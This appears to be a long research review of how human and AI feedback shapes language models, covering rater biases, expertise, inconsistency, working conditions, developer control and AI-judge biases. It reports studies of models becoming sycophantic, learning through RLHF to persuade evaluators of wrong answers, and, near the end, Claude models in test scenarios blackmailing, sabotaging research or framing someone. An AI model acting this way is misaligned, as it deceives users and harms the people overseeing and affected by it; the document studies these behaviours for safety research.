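Confident wording is one of the best-documented sources of shared error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer the same prompts in cautious and authoritative tones. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed more factual errors in answers that sounded confident. In a separate test of overall quality, a refusal lowered an answer's score far more than a factual error did.

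The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their own labels weren't a neutral standard. But later work supports the same conclusion. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

Raters can also favour answers that match the user's beliefs, and Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that this preference remained after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this preference makes a trained model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false belief. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that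 corrected the user. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

Rejecting only the most blatant flattery may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten answers that endorse the user's mistake. They choose each of nine answers over the correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is absurdly flattering, only 5% of the time. On average, the ten answers score 0.11 points below the correction.

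If the model originally agrees half the time, using the ten answers equally often, very cautious training (β = 10) barely changes that rate, to 49.8%. With β at 0.1, the model agrees 87% of the time, because it drops the absurd answer and gives the nine subtler ones more often. To prevent this, raters would also have to recognise the subtle mistakes, and specialist knowledge should help most with those.

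Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training could even teach a model to persuade people of wrong answers. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten engineering and computing students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, but they accepted wrong answers more often after the models' reinforcement learning:

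| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later described serious problems they had found in the code. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models didn't receive the stories, so they could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it.

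Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward increase at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

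The people in the original study did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the cause may have been the faulty setup rather than RLHF in general. In that setup, the reward model had no access to the story. A human rater who lacks the source document, the time to read it or the knowledge to understand it is in much the same position.

### Specialists and non-specialists as judges

Untrained raters can all miss the same problem when they judge emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist. They measured how often it endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame, which can feel supportive but may make a conflict worse.

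Clinically trained raters and members of the public then judged a sample of the answers. A majority vote of the untrained raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both trained raters had identified. Majority voting should remove many individual slips, so many of the misses were probably errors the raters shared. The untrained raters also rated the friend and therapist answers about equally helpful, although the friend answers endorsed users' views more often. Training a reward model on their preferences would therefore have done little to discourage such endorsements.

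The 60% figure leaves out endorsements that only one of the trained raters noticed, so it doesn't show how well the untrained raters did on less clear-cut cases.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found that experts' reliability depended heavily on the question. Three experts judged 200 conversations on 21 aspects of empathy, with a typical chance-corrected agreement of 0.58. They agreed more about visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (0.77), than about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of someone's experience (0.29). The experts agreed more consistently than the crowd workers, but their low scores on some questions suggest that expertise can't make up for a vague question.

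Specialist knowledge can also make more difference to finding errors than to choosing the better answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medication. All three levels preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time, but they disagreed about how many answers contained factual errors:

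| Evaluator's level | Preferred the physician's answer | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers | Found errors in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

A beginner could have supplied nearly the same preference comparisons as the expert here. That may be because the physicians' answers were so much better than the chatbot's. Two good chatbot answers would be harder to rank. The extra errors the expert found would matter more for writing a rubric or correcting an answer, provided they were real errors. More experience did not always mean finding more errors, since the advanced evaluator found fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did.

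In creative writing, specialists and the public can have opposite preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 people with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated readers made 10,920 judgments of human and AI passages. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers preferred the AI passages for quality. The general readers barely agreed with one another (0.08 after correcting for chance, versus 0.41 for the writers).

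The difference between experts' and general readers' preferences almost disappeared with a better model. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts initially preferred the human passage in about 83% of comparisons, and general readers in about 44%. After the researchers trained the AI on a particular author's books, the figures fell to about 38% and 31%. The researchers suggest that training removed the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to recognise AI writing. If so, specialists' feedback may be valuable for correcting a particular weakness, but lose much of its advantage over general readers' feedback once the model has improved.

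*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one group of readers, mostly non-specialists, put more weight on features such as readability and varied vocabulary. This is a difference in taste, and calling it an error assumes that people with literary training should decide what good writing is. A developer making a chatbot for the public might reasonably prefer the non-specialists' judgments.

Developers also have to verify that their specialists have the relevant skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as English-language experts were right 68.5% of the time, no better than those who didn't (69.0%). Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect the recruitment site didn't make clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics.

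Ordinary crowd judgments may do little to improve a reward model, even when the raters are careful. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with other automatic measures of quality, notes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters. In those cases, only the best human labels would improve the models further, which helps explain why developers pay so much for specialists.

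### Errors that specialists share

Specialists can share blind spots. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested an AI system that answered questions about academic papers. Only one set out to check whether its citations were correct, though others came across wrong ones by chance. If researchers rating answers for training checked citations as rarely, nine out of ten could give high scores to answers with invented references. Hiring more of them would not correct this, but instructing them to open every reference might.

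Trained professionals sometimes share the general public's preferences. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers above answers written by therapists. The AI answers may have been better, or both groups may have responded to a clear and encouraging style. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

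A specialist working slightly outside their field may rely too much on an AI's explanation. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts saw where their judgments differed from a model's, along with its reasoning where available, and could keep or change their answers. Those with less expertise in the exact topic adopted the model's answer more often. Some of them probably learned from the explanation. But if a model showed many such experts the same mistake, they could all change their answers to match it.

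Specialists who grade answers to their own prompts could introduce another bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may prefer answers that confirm a misconception in their own question, and that having someone else judge the answers would reduce this effect, but they haven't tested the idea. Expert marketplaces could have this problem because a person hired to write difficult questions may also grade the answers.

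Many disagreements between specialists don't come from a shared bias. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Any two agreed about 71% of the time, close to the 73% OpenAI reported for its InstructGPT raters. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but using specialists clearly doesn't end disagreement. All the judgments came from a pool of 16 people, so individual leanings could still affect the combined results.

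Better instructions can help even highly paid experts agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, used experts hired through Surge AI for $250 an hour. They agreed unanimously on whether an answer was correct 61% of the time at first, and 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. Greater agreement makes random error less likely, but the experts could still all be applying the same mistaken instruction.

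### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters give conflicting judgments of the same or similar material. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three identical exchanges in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. One PluriHarms rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similarly dangerous requests about a nuclear reactor.

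Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people sometimes have no real preference about an answer and invent one because the task requires it. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave substantially different scores to identical material. In 57% of these, they judged that the material offered no plausible basis for a preference. In another 32%, they thought the person had interpreted the answer differently each time, for example as balanced once and evasive the next.

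Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters considered the prompts more harmful. The paper's summary says this filtering moved the average rating by 13.2 points, but its results section gives 13.2 as the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the results section is right and both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

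Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency, but the scale could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a prompt deserves 90 out of 100. Someone who answers at random will average 50, so a pool with many such people will seem lenient even though none of them favours leniency. Someone who gives every prompt 100 will look perfectly consistent and very strict. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show good judgment, and the stricter scores weren't necessarily right.

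Raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency. Asking raters some questions twice may therefore improve consistency more than recruiting a different kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models with and without the inconsistent raters, so it is unknown whether removing them would produce a better chatbot.

### Could distress change raters' preferences?

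Data workers who read about violence or abuse for months might begin to judge emotional answers differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged distress could make raters prefer chatbots that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and are slow to suggest practical help. If many raters worked under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

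If distressed raters made 20% of the judgments and became 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the share of all judgments favoring that answer would rise by 3 points. If the judgments were otherwise evenly split and β were 0.1, training would multiply the model's odds of giving that answer by about 3.3.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce behave statistically like a smaller one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group. These raters would provide as much independent information as about 48 unrelated people. Hiring more raters into the same five groups could never raise that number above 50. Recruiting in new places would help more, though it would not remove distress that was common everywhere.

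The paper makes five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they spend longer with disturbing material.
2. In affected models, the comforting style is strongest in conversations about trauma or loneliness and weakest in neutral ones.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most in how they answer emotional prompts.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models spend much more of their answer on validation than on steering the user towards coping strategies or other help.
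5. On sensitive prompts, such as those mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support and less likely to give a standard refusal.

Nobody has measured the proposed effect, and the figures for its size and the correlation are illustrations. Only the first prediction directly concerns raters, and testing it would require developers' and suppliers' private records. A comforting chatbot would be weak evidence of the effect because its developer might have wanted that style. Chi and colleagues' results offer another explanation, since untrained raters with no known exposure to disturbing material also missed many uncritical endorsements.

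Most of the evidence of distress comes from content moderation and the labelling of harmful text. The Nairobi workers who labelled such text for OpenAI are not known to have compared chatbot answers. Distress could affect preference data if people moved between that work and comparing answers, or if the conversations they compared were disturbing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that public evidence doesn't show how often either happens.

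### Pay, speed and fatigue

In the best experiment on pay and instructions, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, 2023) randomly assigned 307 people to classify images using precise rules, incomplete rules or a general standard. Everyone received £4.50, and some people in each group could earn another £3 for accuracy.

People with precise rules were 14% more accurate than those with a general standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by only 3%. The group with both was the most accurate and got about 87% of the labels right. Its members took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the group with neither, which was the fastest. A supplier that rewards speed may therefore discourage the care that produces better labels, although the experiment did not test different time limits.

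The bonus depended on accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a supplier raised everyone's wages. Higher wages might attract more skilled people or persuade experienced ones to stay, but a short experiment couldn't detect either effect. An accuracy bonus is also harder to use in preference comparisons, because they often have no known correct answer, and paying raters to agree with the majority would reward them for repeating its errors.

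Wen and colleagues' study is weak evidence about time pressure because everyone judging the same task had the same time limit. A proper test would randomly assign raters either three or thirty minutes to judge the same answers. If the extra time helped them catch confidently stated factual errors, Mercor's shrinking time targets could make the data worse. Some specialists there keep working unpaid past their time limit, which would protect quality.

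No published experiment seems to have measured how fatigue affects preference comparisons. A supplier could test this by showing raters some of the same pairs early and late in a shift, with enough other work in between that they would probably forget their first choices. Fatigue would mainly add random error if the changes in their choices followed no pattern, but if raters chose the shorter or more confident answer more often late in the shift, they would share an error that a reward model could learn.

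## How much do the developer's own choices decide?

A developer can override raters' views on almost any question where it is willing to spell out what it wants, because it chooses the raters, writes their instructions, checks their work and combines their votes. Raters' own views matter most on questions the instructions don't cover, particularly those about tone and contested subjects. No published experiment seems to have measured how many of a chatbot's preference comparisons involve such questions.

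### The case that raters hardly matter

If raters apply the developer's rules, and lose the work when they don't, a Kenyan and an American should choose the same answers. Moving the work from one country to the other would then change the model very little.

InstructGPT offers some evidence that a developer's instructions can give a model habits even if the raters don't have those habits themselves. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and it suspected that this was partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

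OpenAI also hired a second group of raters through the same suppliers, without a screening test, and used none of their judgments in training. These new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the original raters did. In a separate test, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% for raters in the group left out.

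A loss of less than three points suggests that one InstructGPT rater could replace another with little effect. But the new raters came from the same suppliers as the old ones, and GPT-3 was easy to beat. OpenAI did not test replacing Filipino raters with Kenyan ones, or generalists with doctors.

### Four points of control

Coyne divides the developer's decisions into selection, instructions, validation and aggregation. Each can shrink or widen the difference between two rater pools. The earlier example about lending money to a cousin shows how. In that example, 80% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the cautious answer.

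**Selection.** Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups apply, and applicants must match the developer's answers on at least 30 of 40 test items to pass. If people in group A match the developer 80% of the time and people in group B 70% of the time, about 84% of group A and 31% of group B will pass. The resulting pool will be about 73% group A. If suppliers in two countries both used this test, their pools would become more similar. Testing how well applicants knew their own country's customs would make the pools less similar.

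**Instructions.** If the developer's instructions say that advice about lending must mention the risk of losing the money, both groups can choose the cautious answer without changing their own views on lending. If rules like this settle 90% of comparisons, the average difference between the groups falls from 40 points to 4. But the groups still differ by 40 points on the remaining 10%, and the reward model can learn whichever view is more common there.

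The wording of a question can also widen the difference. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Raters in Nairobi and Ohio could give the same answer to the policy question, but they may think of different people when they answer the one about offence.

**Validation.** A developer can check raters against its own answers or against each other. If its own answer to the lending question is the cautious one, group A will match it 80% of the time and group B 40%, whatever the mix of the pool. Checking raters against each other tends to favour the majority. In a pool that is 80% group A, a group A rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 63% of the time, and a group B rater 46%. In a pool that is 80% group B, the figures are 49% for group A and 50% for group B. Dropping the raters who agree least with their colleagues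 could therefore widen the difference between two pools' answers.

The way a developer combines votes can widen or hide a difference between two pools of annotators. Suppose the cautious answer has 68% support in one pool and 48% in the other. If three people judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice, those figures become 76% and 47%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 29. When both pools lean the same way, majority voting can hide the difference. With 25 votes per pair, 68% support becomes about 97%, and 90% support becomes nearly 100%.

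To save money, OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one contractor each. For those comparisons, the reward model could only average raters' views across similar prompts rather than on the same pair.

### What raters are for

Whether a change of raters should matter depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters can extend the developer's judgment by making the choices it would make if it had the time. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that a group representing the public decides how the model should behave and the developer accepts the decision even if it disagrees.

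The last column of this table applies these roles to a change of workforce:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the work | Should replacing the pool change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People who choose as the developer would | Against the developer's answers | No, any difference is an error |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | By agreement among raters | Only if the new raters know more or less |
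| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement with each other or the developer | Yes, if the new raters come from a different community |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement with each other or the developer | Yes, if the new raters represent a different public |

Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to the developer, because it is the developer's product. People with evidence about the facts should judge whether a medicine dose is correct, while whether repeating a word from a song is offensive depends on the community's standards. Representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a position on a political controversy. By this reasoning, replacing Kenyan generalists with American doctors could improve judgments about doses, but it would be a bad way to learn what Kenyans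 find offensive.

Coyne therefore recommends collecting feedback on each quality separately, with different raters and checks. This would take more computing, and the developer would still have to decide how much each one counts when the qualities conflict.

People whom a developer screens for agreement with its own views are not independent representatives, so the developer can't also give them authority over the model's values. A developer that did so could claim that the public had chosen those values while keeping control of them itself. Coyne compares this to laundering responsibility.

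### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of raters extending the developer's judgment. Besides testing whether applicants could spot sensitive text, OpenAI compared the applicants' rankings with those of its own researchers, again with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. It also scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, looking for an average of at least 6 out of 7.

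Anthropic's early assistant is closer to the evidence model. Its crowd workers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and Anthropic banned only a few of them for very poor work. The company hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

Anthropic still kept some control. It discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted their independent judgment. Chalkidis notes that the company threw out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. It also collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, then adjusted how much each set counted. Workers could therefore influence what the model treated as harmful, but had less say over how much harmlessness counted against helpfulness.

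Replacing the raters should have mattered more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic let its raters decide more. Neither company appears to have tested this by collecting the same comparisons in another country.

Both cases are in the past, and developers keep the instructions for newer models mostly secret. Among the documents Chalkidis examined, which go up to August 2025, only OpenAI's work on InstructGPT came with its full rater guidelines. Alibaba's report on its Qwen 2.5 models has just a brief paragraph on each of six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and avoiding bias. Without the full instructions, outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot's habit came from a rule or from the raters' own taste. Lambert points out that outsiders also can't check whether the finished model behaves as the instructions specified.

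### Where the instructions run out

Even detailed instructions leave decisions to raters. In the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. It made an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a "high stakes" subject such as a loan application. A rater judging advice about lending to a cousin would have to decide whether a family loan counts as high stakes, and two raters following the rule faithfully could choose different answers.

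Raters can also read the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. A rater who always reads it the same way will answer consistently, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the problem. The developer would have to interview raters about how they understand the instructions, or test statistically whether groups of raters respond differently to the same items. A clearer definition may resolve disagreement about what "helpful" means, but if raters understand the word in the same way and have different values, a stricter definition would impose the developer's choice.

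A client can impose its reading of a text even when the worker's own culture suggests another. A platform worker in Venezuela described a task on hateful posts where the client did not count sentences like "kick the latinos out" as hateful. As a Latin American, he would have read it differently, but the client would have marked that answer wrong.

Tone is particularly hard to specify. A developer can remove some habits directly, as Meta did when it removed answers with too many emojis or apologies from Llama 3's training data. It is harder to write a rule that separates a warm answer from a patronising one. Examples help, but raters still have to work out what the examples have in common. So although Coyne would leave tone to the developer, raters may end up deciding some of it.

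### Workers who try to guess what the client wants

Workers don't necessarily fill gaps in the instructions with their own values. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two outsourcing firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and 24 interviews with workers, managers and computer-vision specialists. Staff at both firms defined quality similarly, as doing what the client expected.

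The Sofia firm labelled people in photographs by sex, age group and one of seven ethnic categories that the client had chosen. Miceli and colleagues repeatedly asked how anyone could tell, for example, whether a person was over 65. The question surprised the worker managing the project, who said the task was easy because the client's email contained all the information. The firm's founder said that in doubtful cases they would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say".

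When a potential client let workers in Buenos Aires invent their own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the workers still tried to work out what the client would want. A quality analyst described trying to think as the client would, and a reviewer worried about the ambiguity. On an earlier project, the reviewer had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong.

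This study is about image labelling at two firms that recruit from poor or vulnerable groups, so raters comparing chatbot answers may behave differently. But it weakens the assumption that workers use their own values to decide whatever the client doesn't specify. Cultural differences could still affect the ratings when workers guess what the client wants. People in Nairobi and Manila may have different ideas of how an American company wants its chatbot to sound, though nobody seems to have tested this.

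Workers also defer for different reasons. Some crowd platforms warn in the task instructions that they will ban workers and withhold their pay for inaccurate answers. Personal relationships can matter too. At a San Francisco start-up, contractors in the Philippines treated their American managers as generous patrons, partly to keep the managers feeling responsible for them.

Specialists may defer less to developers. A lawyer who can earn $400 an hour elsewhere has less to fear from a rejected answer than a worker in Sofia or Caracas. Developers also hire specialists for knowledge they lack themselves, so it is harder for them to write an answer key and drop everyone who departs from it. The move from generalists to specialists could give raters more influence on technical questions, but developers can still insist on their own views on tone or politics as easily as before.

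### Choosing a pool on purpose

A developer that wants the raters' views to count can recruit a representative pool. In the PRISM simulation, a representative pool served people who weren't White better than an all-White pool did. But a small representative pool can leave out small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random pool of 40 people has a 67% chance of including none of its members. Coyne therefore distinguishes representation from diversity, which may require recruiting more people from a small group than is proportional to its share of the population.

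Recruiting this way is expensive, and the law can restrict it. OpenAI, for example, could not legally hire InstructGPT raters by demographic group. Chalkidis found no sign that the major developers had adopted such methods in their main products.

Asking the public to choose written principles takes less work than asking them to compare thousands of answers. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults helped write the principles for a model. Chalkidis reports that the resulting model was less socially biased on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and more likely to respond on contentious subjects. He thinks a principle on disability rights that Anthropic later added for Claude probably came from this project. All the participants lived in the United States, so people in Kenya, India and the Philippines had no say.

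Reweighting is cheaper because the developer can use the comparisons it already has, but it makes the result less precise. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that the judgments of a minority group could count for more when a text particularly affects that group. Suppose a pool has 24 raters from group A and 6 from group B, and the developer gives the groups equal weight. Each rater from group B then counts four times as much as one from group A, and the pool provides only as much information as about 19 equally weighted people. Six people also determine half the result. If the pool contains nobody from group B, reweighting cannot add that group's views.

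Other methods adjust the weights during training to help whichever group the model serves worst. Coyne cites a version that Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The lending example shows how this can leave the majority worse off. A chatbot that always gives the cautious answer satisfies 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Giving each answer half the time satisfies 50% of both groups, the best possible result for the less satisfied group. If group A makes up 70% of users, the share of all users who get the answer they prefer falls from 68% to 50%.

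A developer can also keep each rater's views separate. In "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each rater would judge a text. The developer then chooses a jury, for example half women and a quarter people over 60, and the jurors' predicted votes decide the label. The developer can change the jury without paying for new judgments. Coyne quotes the researchers' warning that properly counting minority groups' labels lowers a classifier's measured performance, because no single decision can satisfy people who disagree.

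Such a model also needs raters whose views are stable enough to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person in PRISM scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases. A model of an individual rater could fit some of these swings as if they reflected personal values.

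## When AI gives the feedback, whose values and errors does it pass on?

AI judges pass on the leanings of the people who wrote their training text, rated earlier models and drafted their instructions. They also make their own mistakes, such as overrating answers that resemble what they would have written. Replacing human raters with AI therefore gives more influence to the people who choose the judge and write its principles, most of whom work for the developer.

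### The people behind an AI judgment

An AI judge's first biases come from the text it learned to predict. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten published reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the answers by score. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference comparisons, but one scored "Freedom" highest and the other "Love".

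The underlying language models already differed in the same way before preference training, so the differences did not come from raters. Human feedback did narrow the gap. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, those built on Llama and Gemma became similar after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but those built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. One-word answers are a narrow test, and many AI judges are prompted chatbots rather than reward models. But those chatbots were trained on the same kind of text, so choosing a judge probably also means choosing some of its values.

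Many AI judges have also been through preference training, so earlier raters influence their verdicts. Some developers pass human judgments on more directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to build large preference datasets in which a program finds comparisons similar to the new one that people have already labelled, and puts them in the AI judge's prompt as examples. A mistake that those people made repeatedly could then spread to many new labels.

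A few scored examples can change an AI judge's standards. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares how people and models scored the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5. People gave the top score 88% of the time, and Google's Gemini Flash only 1%. With four examples in its prompt, Gemini Flash's figure rose to 68%. The person who scores such examples can have far more influence than an ordinary rater.

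### Influence moves to whoever writes the principles

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, each of the 16 principles applied to about 11,400 AI comparisons, so rewriting one principle would have changed the instructions for 6% of the labels. By comparison, each person in a pool of 40 raters who share the work equally supplies 2.5% of the labels.

AI labels can also be more sensitive than human labels to task design. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared the share of tweets labelled as hate speech across versions of the same task. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points for people and 5.1 for AI models. For offensive language, it was 3.3 and 4.6 points. The comparison is rough because people and models worked with different sets of versions. But developers can't assume that a change to the task will affect both in the same way. Asking about hate speech and offensive language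 together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points and raised the models' share by 2.7.

Anthropic's current principles are much longer than the 2022 list. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. The credits name five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, so earlier versions of Claude helped write a text that later versions learn from.

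Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how much such a document can do. They placed Claude models in fictional situations where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. One model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this rate only to 15%.

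The researchers then tried examples in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma they face. Claude drafted an answer, reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Training on the rewritten answers cut misbehaviour to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than before, even though Claude had also been told to follow the constitution when writing the first drafts.

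In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. AI models wrote the documents, stories, dilemmas and answers, so the constitution was the main place where people spelled out the values they wanted.

Anthropic's preference model, which it used for RLHF, was worse here at selecting good training examples than an AI judge with written instructions. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at judging how a model should behave in these situations. Anthropic's existing RLHF data consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no examples of models using software tools on their own, so a model trained on that human feedback would have the same gap.

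These experiments are good evidence that written principles can change behaviour. But almost any set of principles would forbid blackmail, so the experiments don't show how strongly a constitution affects answers to questions that divide people, or whether different authors would have produced a noticeably different Claude.

### Principles drafted by the public

Written principles make it practical to ask the public what a model should value, because people can discuss and vote on a sentence. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gave this as a reason for working with Anthropic on the 2023 experiment in which American adults helped draft a model's principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that developers should not be the only ones who decide how models behave.

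Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that the organisers sought a sample that roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and region, and invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an open-source platform for public deliberation. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that they agreed with parts of the company's in-house constitution and differed from it elsewhere.

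The public had a real say in the wording, but Anthropic and its partner still chose the country, the platform and the method of training. An AI model also had to interpret the rules. If the public voted for a chatbot that "respects people's beliefs", the model would have to decide whether a message to a bereaved user should mention God. It would probably rely on leanings from its training, much as human raters use their own judgment when their instructions don't cover a case.

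### Position, length and a judge's own answers

Some AI judges favour an answer because it comes first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. A judge that ignored order would choose each position half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent verdicts are weak evidence that a judge is right.

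Developers can cancel most of this error by averaging the verdicts from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did at Google. If they only randomise the order, neither kind of answer gains an advantage, but the labels become less informative.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and a judge's verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). That is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often more complete and a good judge should sometimes prefer them for it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness by testing answers padded with filler and answers with useful content cut out. Most of its five judges tended to prefer longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. For judges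 that handle images as well as text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length was a bigger problem than position.

A model's bias towards its own answers is harder to correct. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. To separate favouritism from quality, it compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer got from the other seven. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, which suggests that the models were not favouring answers simply because they were their own. More likely, a model uses similar standards when it writes and when it judges.

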